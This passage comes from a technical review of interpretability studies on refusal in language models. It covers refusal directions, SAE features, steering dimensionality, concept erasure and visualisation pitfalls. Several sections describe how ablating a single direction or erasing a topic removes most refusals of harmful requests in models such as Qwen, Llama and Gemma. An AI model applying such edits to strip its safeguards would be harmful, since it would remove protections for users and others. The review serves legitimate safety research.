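Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Ablating a direction computed from safety prompts nearly eliminated refusals in most of the safety categories, but about 30–50% of refusals remained in the four non-safety categories. The range was 34–45% in Gemma and wider in Llama 3 8B (11–49%) and Qwen 7B (15–47%). Gemma's results are the easiest to interpret because it had originally refused all of these test prompts, while the other two models got the same prompts whether or not they would have refused them. In Gemma, then, ablating a safety direction removed more than half of the non-safety refusals, but far from all of them.

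The same difference between adding and removing appeared with concept cones, probably because adding more of a direction can make up for a small overlap with the one that controls refusal, while ablation can't. If the cosine between the two directions is q, ablating the first from an activation that lies along the second leaves

1 − q²

of the refusal component, so a cosine of 0.5 leaves 75% of it in place.

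### One direction for many categories

A direction built from many categories could do better than one built from any single category, because the parts that are specific to each category partly average out. Suppose each category direction is the sum of a shared part c and a specific part sᵢ of the same length, with all of these parts at right angles. Any two category directions then have a cosine of 0.5. If the component along c controls refusal, ablating one category direction from an activation along c leaves half of that component. The average of all eleven directions is

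c + (s₁ + … + s₁₁)/11

In the average, the shared part keeps its full length, while the specific part shrinks to 1/√11 of its length. Ablating this average leaves 1/12 of the refusal component, about 8%.

Joad and colleagues tested this idea by pooling prompts from all eleven categories to compute one direction. They report that ablating it ended 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma on test prompts from every category. Most single-category directions ended far fewer on the same prompts. If these figures hold up, one linear edit can suppress refusals given for many different reasons, even though the category directions point different ways.

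Their detailed results support a weaker version of this claim. The Qwen figure matches the result for a direction built from a single safety dataset rather than a mixture. The Llama and Gemma figures match the best of five samples from a filtered mixture. With an unfiltered mixture, the average over five samples was only 35–46%.

| Model | Median of the eleven category directions | Unfiltered mixture, average | Headline direction, all requests | Headline direction, safety and policy | Headline direction, other requests |
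|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 6.5% | 35.0% | 87.1% | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.5% | 37.9% | 69.5% | 78.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 45.8% | 81.1% | 96.9% | 40.6% |

The filtered mixture didn't depend much on a lucky sample in Llama, where it averaged 66%, or in Gemma, where it averaged 79%. It averaged 51% in Qwen. The Llama figures are probably somewhat too high, because the test prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama might have answered some of them without any edit.

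Even the directions behind the main results removed some kinds of refusal more effectively than others. In Gemma, the edit removed almost all refusals of safety and policy requests but only 41% of the rest. Still, directions estimated from an unfiltered mixture of requests typically worked much better than those from a single category, as expected from the averaging argument. The best directions worked on a wide range of requests. The remaining refusals may depend on other directions, or on a part of the shared direction missing from the estimate.

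The results also depended heavily on how the researchers chose the prompts. In Gemma, two directions came from differently selected prompts in the same safety dataset. Ablating one removed 96% of refusals of safety and policy requests, while ablating the other removed 2.5%.

### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the directions have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary:

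x ≈ b + z₁(x)d₁ + z₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. Most of these strengths are zero for any given activation.

For each category, they ranked Gemma's features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. At each of the three layers they examined, all eleven categories shared between 878 and 893 of their top 1,000 features. They describe these shared features as a reusable core of refusal features, with a longer tail of features tied to particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers and requests to transcribe audio.

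The overlap may be inflated. An autoencoder of the same size for the same model has only about 91 features active at a time, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. If the ranking breaks ties the same way for every category, these features could appear on all eleven lists.

Other evidence for a shared core avoids this problem. For each category, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the top ten features. Adding this average to the activations usually raised refusal rates similarly to the original directions, while random features had much weaker effects. A shared core would explain why directions with modest cosine similarity to each other can all cause refusal, and why a mixture of categories gives a better direction for ablation.

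It's harder to establish what the shared features represent. Joad and colleagues used a language model to label them, and the labels changed with the example prompts it was given. It labeled one feature as being about messages that harm the public when the examples came from all the datasets, but about unsupported media when they came from requests beyond a model's abilities. The feature might represent both, or the labels might just describe the examples.

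Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested whether they could stop one kind of refusal without stopping another. They compared harmful requests with prompts about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its instructions, and picked a group of features associated with each. The unedited Gemma 2 9B refused every test prompt of both kinds.

| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
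|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Group for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Group for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no effect. The results appear to show a double dissociation, in which each targeted edit affects one behaviour and largely spares the other. This suggests that Gemma doesn't use exactly the same features for both kinds of refusal.

The table overstates the drop in refusals for questions about the model, because its percentages come from a classifier that looks for characteristic phrases. When a language-model judge classified the replies, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, but deflections, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the question, rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of replies after the edit were neither. For harmful requests, the judge classified 75% of replies after the edit as refusals or deflections. Each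 kind of prompt had at most 20 test examples. When Khindkar and Povarova removed the harmful-request features at a late layer instead, the edit also affected replies to questions about the model.

Features can also change the wording of a refusal without ending it. Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while the model answered ten questions about itself. It still refused most of them, but the rate of safety-related words and phrases rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size produced rates of 1.1 to 2.2. The list of phrases included "I cannot provide", so part of the increase is a shift to more formulaic refusals. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that the directions affect the reason given as well as the refusal rate.

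Removing features in this way is a nonlinear edit. It subtracts the sum of zⱼ(x)dⱼ over the chosen features. Each feature's strength zⱼ(x) is zero until the activation passes a threshold, so the edit changes different prompts along different directions. But Khindkar and Povarova didn't compare it with a linear edit that removes the same feature directions from every prompt, so their result doesn't show that the nonlinearity helped.

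### Refusals that follow an instruction

Wang and colleagues tested refusals outside these categories, in which a model declines an ordinary question because of an instruction in the prompt to refuse everything. They wanted to find the smallest number of dimensions needed to control such refusals reliably, which they called the behaviour's steering dimensionality. A behaviour has a steering dimensionality of t if control improves as the subspace grows to t dimensions and then levels off.

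Their definition covers both adding and removing directions, and in both cases only coherent replies count as successes.

The researchers tested subspaces with one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. To build the subspaces, they collected 200 differences between pairs of activations and summarised these by three methods: clustering, singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA). The pairs came from harmful and harmless prompts for safety refusals, and from refusing and helpful replies for refusal in general.

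One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models. Adding it caused refusals, and removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, even when the prompt told them to refuse such requests. Larger subspaces helped little more, and ablating three or five dimensions began to make Qwen's replies incoherent.

All three methods found an effective safety direction in Qwen, but PCA did not find one in Llama. This is probably because PCA subtracts the average difference before computing directions, so it can miss what the pairs have in common. Suppose two pairs differ by (5, 1) and (5, −1). The main direction under SVD is (1, 0), which is also the direction of the average difference. PCA subtracts the average, (5, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so its main direction is (0, 1).

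Ablating the safety subspace did little to stop refusals caused by a blanket instruction to refuse. Ablating the subspaces built from refusing and helpful replies didn't reliably stop them either, even with five dimensions. In Llama, adding these directions worked better as their number rose to three, but ablating them had little effect on any kind of refusal tested. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but damaged the coherence of the replies. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

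### Why failure at five dimensions doesn't show nonlinearity

In the same experiment, ablating five directions built from replies did not stop Llama from refusing harmful requests that came with no instruction to refuse. Ablating one direction built from harmful and harmless prompts stopped these refusals. The first ablation therefore failed on these requests because of the choice of directions, not because removing refusal required more dimensions or a nonlinear edit.

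The choice of directions could also explain the failure on instructed refusals. Wang and colleagues took activations at the end of a finished reply, from text that included the question and the reply but no instruction to refuse. Their directions may therefore reflect what a completed refusal looks like, rather than how an instruction leads a model to start one. It might be better to compare activations just before the model replies to the same question with and without the instruction.

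Steering dimensionality is also a minimum over all possible subspaces, so the failure of a few five-dimensional subspaces doesn't show that the minimum is above five. Even if the minimum is higher, removing more than five directions might work, as in the earlier example where either of two coordinates could cause refusal.

Wang and colleagues also tested only ablation to zero. They didn't try an affine edit that sets the components to values typical of prompts without the instruction, so their results can't rule out affine edits, even within the subspaces they used.

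Instructed refusals are an unusual target because the model is doing what the prompt asked. A successful edit has to stop it from obeying one instruction without stopping it from obeying others. If the model uses the same directions to represent the instruction to refuse and other instructions, a linear edit might damage its ability to follow instructions in general. A nonlinear edit could plausibly do better, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

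The broad effect of the mixed direction is compatible with these results. Joad and colleagues used requests that a model might decline because of their content, while Wang and colleagues used ordinary questions with an order to refuse. A model could use one shared signal for all eleven categories and a separate process for following instructions. The mixed direction also came from prompts, before the model replied, so it may have captured the decision to refuse better than directions taken from finished replies.

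The two groups also counted success differently. Joad and colleagues counted any reply that their classifier did not label as a refusal, while Wang and colleagues also required the reply to be coherent. Ablating the mixed direction also left many non-safety refusals in place, especially in Gemma. A useful test would be to ablate the mixed direction in a model instructed to refuse harmless questions, and to score the replies by the stricter standard. If the model then answered coherently, instructed refusals would depend on the same signal after all.

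### Refusing a request that the model treats as harmless

Kinds of refusal may also differ in whether the model internally represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal (see the first section), and found that a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless. Erasing the model's information about harm might not prevent this kind of over-refusal, because that information already indicates that the request is harmless.

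A supplementary analysis by Joad and colleagues is consistent with this. They computed a direction for over-refusal by comparing harmless prompts that a model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, so harmfulness didn't differ between the two sets. The usual direction compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. The average cosine between the two directions was only about 0.10, so the usual direction may largely reflect harm. However, the estimates for over-refusal were less stable, and the average cosine was 0.39 with the usual direction from another dataset.

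Their ablation results don't show whether removing the safety direction stops over-refusal. The refusal rate on harmless prompts was close to zero after the edit, but the test used only harmless prompts that Gemma had answered before the edit. For Gemma, at least, the low rate shows only that the edit didn't create new refusals.

A later study, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), gives mixed support for the separation between harm and refusal. It reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In Qwen2.5 14B, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the model's judgements. In Llama 3.1 8B, it initially reversed 23%, but none in a follow-up that matched the size of the edit to a random control. The harm direction may therefore have a causal role in some models and little or none in others.

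The same study compared what refusal depends on in four models. In two of them, refusal seemed to depend on information about harm, although only one of these results came from an intervention. In the third, it seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. A linear edit aimed at harm could therefore fail to remove refusals in models that rely on broader moral content, even if a different linear edit would remove them.

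### Erasing the topic instead of the refusal

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) used LEACE, the affine method that equalises class means, to study refusals of politically sensitive requests. They erased information about politics rather than refusal. They fitted the eraser by comparing 150 political prompts with 150 prompts on other taboo subjects, then measured refusals on a larger set of political prompts.

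The refusal rate fell from 63% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% in OLMo 7B. Yadav and colleagues interpret the large drop in Llama as a sign that the model is sensitive to political content. If they are right, a linear edit can stop many refusals by removing information about the topic that triggers them. Such an edit might not affect refusals on other topics, but the model would lose information it needs to answer political questions well.

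The edit may have done more than remove politics. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Yadav and colleagues edited in the same way, stopped working altogether. Their refusal rate also leaves out irrelevant or nonsensical replies. In a separate test with reworded prompts and no erasure, 87% of Llama's replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, but Yadav and colleagues don't report the percentage after erasure. Some of the apparent fall in refusals could therefore be a loss of coherence.

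Yadav and colleagues' check on the erasure is also inconclusive. A linear probe distinguished the two sets of prompts perfectly before the edit, and its accuracy fell to 46% in OLMo and 35% in Llama afterwards. They treat accuracy at or below chance as a success. But with equal numbers of political and other prompts, reversing the Llama probe's answers would give 65% accuracy, so the edited activations may still have contained usable information about politics. A better check would be to train a new probe on the edited activations and test it on new prompts.

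## Studies that map activations without changing them

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) recorded activations from six small models, studied their shape, and concluded that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional. Two nonlinear methods of plotting the activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones more cleanly than a linear method did. But this can happen even when a model represents the difference between the prompts linearly.

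### Pictures of six models

The models came from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families and had 0.3 to 3.2 billion parameters. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, a set written for testing attacks on chat models, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Hildebrandt and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, at two points in every layer, and turned it into a point in a flat picture by three methods:

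- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most and plots the components along them. This is a linear map.
- t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) estimates how likely each activation is to be a neighbour of each other one, then arranges the points so that neighbours stay together. It is nonlinear.
- Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) links nearby activations in a graph and looks for a flat layout that preserves the graph. It is also nonlinear.

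They compared the pictures using a separation score that Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018) had introduced in *How deep is deep enough?* The score first rescales every axis to a standard deviation of one half. It is then

score = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √D

where D is the number of axes. Overlapping classes score 0, and −1 indicates very strong separation. The table gives the best score that each method reached at any layer.

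| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.45 | −0.62 | −0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.87 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.44 | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Bloom 560M | −0.41 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Bloom 3B | −0.40 | −0.63 | −0.66 |

In every model, UMAP scored best and PCA scored worst. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best UMAP plot shows the two kinds of prompt as compact, widely separated clusters.

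### What the score measures

A PCA score of −0.44 sounds like a partial failure, but a picture can get about that score when a straight line separates the classes perfectly. Suppose the first axis is 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one, while the second axis is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes. After rescaling, these values become ½ and −½. Two prompts from the same class are then 0 or 1 apart, an average of 0.5. Two prompts from different classes are 1 or √2 apart, an average of 1.21. The score is

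(0.5 − 1.21) / √2 = −0.5

If the second axis follows a bell curve instead, the score is about −0.45. All the PCA scores in the table are near this value. The score reaches −1 only if each class shrinks to a single point, so it measures compactness as well as separation. Schilling and colleagues tested it on two round clusters with centres seven standard deviations apart. A straight line would misclassify about one point in 5,000, yet the clusters scored only −0.72.

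PCA can also miss a linear difference because it ignores the class labels. For example, activations might have three coordinates, where the first two vary widely for reasons unrelated to harm and the third is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows the first two coordinates, so the classes overlap completely. A linear probe that uses the third coordinate makes no mistakes, and ablating that coordinate removes the difference.

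The comparison also favours methods whose results vary, because each score is the best of 32 to 60 pictures per model. The best layer differed between methods. For Qwen2 1.5B, PCA did best near the start of the model and UMAP did best well past the middle.

Schilling and colleagues designed the score to work without projecting the data, partly because t-SNE projections depend heavily on the method's settings. Hildebrandt and colleagues applied it to projected activations. Scoring the full activations would have avoided the distortion from projection, but it might not have shown whether the classes are linearly separable. If only one of 1,500 coordinates separates the classes and the rest are unrelated noise, the score is almost exactly zero, even though a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly.

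### How t-SNE and UMAP change distances

t-SNE starts by giving activation j a probability of being a neighbour of activation i:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two activations, and σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood around i. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the picture stay the same.

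t-SNE draws the same picture when a constant is added to every squared distance between points, so it can make two classes look much more separated than they are. If squared distances are 1 within a class and 4 between classes, points in different classes are twice as far apart as points in the same class. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104, so the distances differ by only 1.5%. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a perfectly clustered t-SNE picture can come from data with arbitrarily weak clustering. They also showed that adding a single point to a dataset can destroy the clusters in its picture.

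Thousands of coordinates unrelated to harm could add a similar amount to every squared distance between a language model's activations. t-SNE is unaffected by such a constant, so it could show two classes as clearly separated clusters when a linear probe separates them just as well. t-SNE might therefore score higher than PCA even if the difference between the classes is purely linear.

The clusters in these plots may exist in the original data. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE shows clusters when the original data have well-separated ones. The distances between clusters are less trustworthy, and the separation score depends on them. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats established advice not to read distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot as distances in the original space, and notes that later work supports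 the same advice for UMAP. It also describes PCA as poorly suited to finding clusters, which makes PCA a weak standard for comparison.

Even defenders of t-SNE and UMAP accept that these methods distort distances. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argued that the pictures they produce distort biological data too much to be useful for exploring it. In reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) showed that both methods keep cells of the same type together. A cell's type could be identified from its neighbours in the picture more than 90% of the time, against less than 62% with PCA. But a standard measure of cluster separation was much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP pictures than in the original data. Lause and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses and testing these in the full space, and advise against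 quantitative analysis of the pictures.

### Probes in the full space

A more direct test of nonlinearity is to compare the accuracy of linear and nonlinear probes trained on the full activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did this with Gemma 3 4B, using prompts from the same two sources as Hildebrandt and colleagues. Two linear probes and a small neural network all reached 99.0% accuracy, so a nonlinear probe could have beaten the linear ones by only about one percentage point. Gemma 3 wasn't among the six models in the pictures, but a linear probe also scored 99.5% on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

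Their other experiments cast doubt on whether these prompts reveal much about harm, let alone refusal. They replaced the harmful content of each AdvBench prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still classified most of the edited prompts as harmful, so their accuracy fell to 21–26%. When the researchers reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes had relied largely on AdvBench's phrasing. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on most pairs of datasets.

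The separation doesn't depend on chat training either. With another set of harmful prompts, linear probes reached at least 99.2% on three base models, which had not yet gone through chat training. The islands in the pictures could therefore reflect a difference in wording that has little to do with refusal. Hildebrandt and colleagues' results for Qwen2 0.5B also suggest this, because the PCA score was best in the first layer, where the model has done very little processing of the text. They did not measure how often the models refused, so they could not compare refused prompts with answered ones.

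*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested linear probes on a harder set of prompts, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in killing a Python process and killing a person. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, and guessing gives 50%. Probes on four base models scored 88–93% on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training, while the best classifier that saw only the text scored 73%, so the probes were using information beyond the words.

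That advantage shrank on a second set of prompts, where the probes scored 67–84% and the text classifier 64%. The probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. A nonlinear probe might do better here, but Tsatsos tested only linear ones. A clear improvement on such prompts would be much stronger evidence of nonlinear encoding than a cleaner visualization, although it would still be evidence about harm rather than refusal.

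### What sub-clusters could suggest

In some plots of Qwen2 1.5B's activations, the harmful prompts split into several groups. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that the model may distinguish between kinds of harmful instructions. This is reasonable and would fit the separate directions that Joad and colleagues found for different categories of request, but the groups could also reflect topic or phrasing, or result from the method used to make the plots.

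Rerunning the method is a useful check, but not a sufficient one. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots change between runs on some datasets, while on others the plots are very stable even though they fit noise. Finding the same groups in the full activations, and then predicting which group a new prompt will join, would be more convincing.

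Real sub-clusters would still not call for a nonlinear edit. Suppose harmful prompts form three groups with average activations m₁, m₂ and m₃, and harmless prompts average m₀. Ablating the subspace spanned by

m₁ − m₀, m₂ − m₀ and m₃ − m₀

gives all four groups the same average. In general, k sub-clusters require at most k directions for this. Equal averages may not stop the refusals, as the clusters under INLP showed, but the sub-clusters suggest trying more directions before trying a curved edit.

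### Models before and after alignment training

Another way to look for refusal is to compare a chat model's activations with those of the base model it was trained from. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, did this for three pairs of models on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Such comparisons usually put the chat model's prompts inside a template of formatting tokens but give the base model plain text, which mixes the effects of training with those of formatting. Nakamura gave both models the same template and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the change on harmful prompts. Using the same template reduced the count by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, to between 12 and 17 directions out of several thousand.

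Even with matched templates, the main axis of change had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, estimated here as the chat model's difference in means. Training had also shifted the activations on harmless prompts, and much of this shift appeared on harmful prompts too. After Nakamura also subtracted the average harmless shift, the cosine rose to 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

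Part of this match follows from the arithmetic. Let a be the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts in the chat model, and b the same difference in the base model. After both corrections, the average change is

a − b

The refusal direction is a, so if b were zero, it would match the change made by training exactly. If a is (4, 3) and b is (0, 3), training has added (4, 0), whose cosine with a is 0.8. The refusal direction then combines a new part with one that the base model already had. The lower figure for Qwen could mean that more of its refusal direction predates alignment training. A high cosine is ambiguous too, because training may have strengthened an existing distinction rather than created a new one.

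Cosines between activations can also be misleading. Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, but a linear probe trained on a base model worked about as well on its successor. Without rescaling the coordinates, cosines within one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos used, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them. Nakamura computed cosines without rescaling, so small differences between the models may not mean much.

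Nakamura then tested the map by ablating the main axes of change. This test used the version of the map that matched templates but did not subtract the harmless shift. Removing one direction ended almost all refusals in Gemma, but the other two models required removing many more directions.

| Directions removed | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
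| 1 | 85% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% |

Llama still refused 87% of the prompts when 20 random directions were removed instead, so the choice of directions mattered. Their order did not reliably indicate their importance, since removing Llama's second-largest axis of change alone had no effect on refusals. The number of directions also doesn't show how many are needed for refusal. Winninger stopped most refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B with one direction, chosen for how well it predicted harm rather than how much training had changed it.

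The refusal rates may overstate the edit's success because Nakamura detected refusals by keywords, so a garbled reply without a keyword would count as an answer. A language-model judge's results matched the keyword count on 150 Llama replies, but none of those replies came from the edits that removed most refusals.

Finding that refusal occupies only a few directions doesn't prove that it is linear, either. Nakamura points out that a complicated nonlinear computation can write its result into a few dimensions. Contrasts unrelated to refusal, such as English versus French, also took up few dimensions in Llama and Gemma.

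### Hypotheses from shape and model family

Both studies found differences between model families that behavioural experiments could follow up. In Hildebrandt and colleagues' PCA plots, harmful and harmless prompts separated early in the Qwen2 models. In the Llama models they were mixed at first and separated gradually, while in the Bloom models the separation peaked fairly early and then weakened. If this separation contributes to refusal, the depth at which an edit works best should differ between families in the same way, but there is no reason to expect this if the separation mostly reflects the prompts' wording.

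Researchers could also test whether the curvature of the activations predicts how well steering works. To test the sub-clusters, they could ablate each one's direction in turn and count refusals in all of them. If each ablation stopped refusals only in its own sub-cluster, the sub-clusters would correspond to separate refusal signals. They would more likely reflect topic or phrasing if a single ablation stopped refusals in all of them.

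## Nonlinear erasure judged by classifiers

Most of the edits in the refusal experiments so far were linear or affine. Researchers have also built nonlinear erasers, mainly to hide attributes such as gender or race from classifiers. The usual test is Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A good eraser prevents a classifier from predicting gender while still letting it predict profession.

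In a test on gender, linear erasure barely lowered a nonlinear probe's accuracy. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a small neural network to read gender from the activations of the language model BERT. The network was right 99.4% of the time before any edit and 98.6% of the time after LEACE, a linear erasure method. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

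### Kernels and the failure to transfer

In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to extend linear erasure to nonlinear probes by using kernels. A kernel scores how similar two points are by comparing features computed from them. For two-dimensional activations x and y, one example is

(x·y)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂²

This is the dot product of the feature lists (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) and (y₁², √2y₁y₂, y₂²). If a linear method uses only dot products, we can replace each one with a kernel, and the method then works with nonlinear features without computing them. This is necessary for the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), because it has infinitely many features.

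In the earlier example, where LEACE had nothing to remove, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. The features (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) are (1, √2, 1) for class A and (1, −√2, 1) for class B, so a linear eraser can remove the difference by setting the middle feature to zero. Every point then has the features (1, 0, 1). But no activation has these features, because x₁x₂ can't be 0 when x₁² and x₂² are both 1. Ravfogel and colleagues had to turn erased features back into activations, so they trained a neural network to find activations whose features were a close match.

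The test used vectors for male-biased and female-biased words. Before erasure, probes with every kernel identified gender more than 99% of the time. When the probe used the same kernel and settings as the eraser, its average accuracy fell to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 97%, whichever kernel the eraser used. Changing the probe's kernel settings was also enough to recover gender. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial probe averaged 59% with the same settings and 98% with different ones. Combining several kernels gave no better protection.

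Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain why the protection doesn't transfer in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Erasing a concept linearly from a kernel's features stops only probes that are linear in those features. In the earlier example, where class A takes the values ±1 and class B takes 0 and ±√2, the feature x² averages 1 in both classes, so a linear probe on x² fails. But (x² − 1)² is 0 throughout class A and 1 throughout class B, so a probe that can square the feature again separates the classes perfectly.

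Kernel erasure did little damage to profession prediction on Bias in Bios, where a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. Ravfogel and colleagues also measured how strongly the word vectors associated male and female names with science and art. Every kernel cut this association score from 1.56 to about 0.74, and so did purely linear erasure. The nonlinear kernels had no advantage on this measure, which doesn't involve training a probe.

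### Matching whole distributions

Later methods use a kernel to measure how different the classes are, but apply the measure to the edited activations themselves. One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average kernel features of two classes. We can compute it from the kernel alone:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) within class 0 + average k(x, x′) within class 1 − 2 × average k(x, x′) between the classes

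With a Gaussian kernel, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only if the two classes have identical distributions, so no probe can distinguish the classes after an edit that brings MMD to zero. MMD can detect differences that means and variances miss. For example, if one class takes the values ±1 with equal probability, and the other takes 0 with probability 1/2 and ±√2 with probability 1/4 each, their means and variances match, but MMD² is about 0.16 with γ = 1.

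LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trains an orthogonal projection to minimize MMD. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer erases more. The training had trouble removing strong linear signals, so the best version applies a form of LEACE first. Both steps are projections, so the whole edit is linear.

Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between features of the activation and features of the label. For two classes, with a share p of the data in class 1,

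HSIC = constant × p²(1 − p)² × MMD²

where the constant depends on how we code the labels. LEOPARD and Obliviator therefore penalise the same difference between the classes, but they edit the activations in different ways. Obliviator trains a small neural network to lower HSIC with gender while keeping it high with the original activations. It then looks for functions of the network's output that have no covariance with gender but are strongly related to the original activations, and uses them as the input to another network. This repeats until probes can barely read gender. If profession labels are available, the method can also use them to decide what to keep. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network in one go instead, the erasure stalled before it was complete.

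The conditional autoencoder from Simai and colleagues also uses HSIC to hide the concept, but reconstruction error to decide what to keep. They argue that HSIC is a poor measure of how much information survives. With a fixed kernel, a network could appear to erase gender just by shrinking the edited activations, which pushes HSIC towards zero without removing any information. Both methods therefore rescale the activations before computing HSIC.

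### What erasure costs

The table gives results on Bias in Bios with BERT. Always guessing the most common profession is right about a third of the time.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| LEOPARD, 250 of 768 dimensions kept | 59.7% | 70.1% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
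| LEOPARD, 150 kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| LEOPARD, 50 kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The two sources used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little. Simai and colleagues used larger networks, trained each gender probe three times and took the highest score. They also reported the best of five training runs for each eraser.

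The LEOPARD results show that a linear edit can nearly defeat nonlinear probes on real activations, but it removes much else too. LEOPARD brought gender accuracy down to 55.9% by discarding 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and profession accuracy fell by 14.5 points. The autoencoder gave similar protection and lost only about 6 points. Simai and colleagues also ran LEOPARD with their own probes, and the autoencoder still had the better trade-off. This is good evidence that, for gender in BERT, a nonlinear edit can preserve more information than a linear edit that hides gender equally well.

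LEOPARD also did worse than nonlinear erasers on tweets, where the task was to hide race, inferred from dialect, and keep sentiment. It reduced race accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear erasers both reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger accept that a projection has to discard many dimensions when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly.

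The loss in profession accuracy also depends on the model. With activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at 76.3%, with gender accuracy at about 57%. With Llama 3.2 1B, it kept profession accuracy at 81%, but gender could still be predicted with 63% accuracy. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator lost little profession accuracy on the DeepSeek model when it was given profession labels. They take this as a sign that the loss comes from how a particular model represents gender and profession, and isn't an inevitable result of the real-world link between the two.

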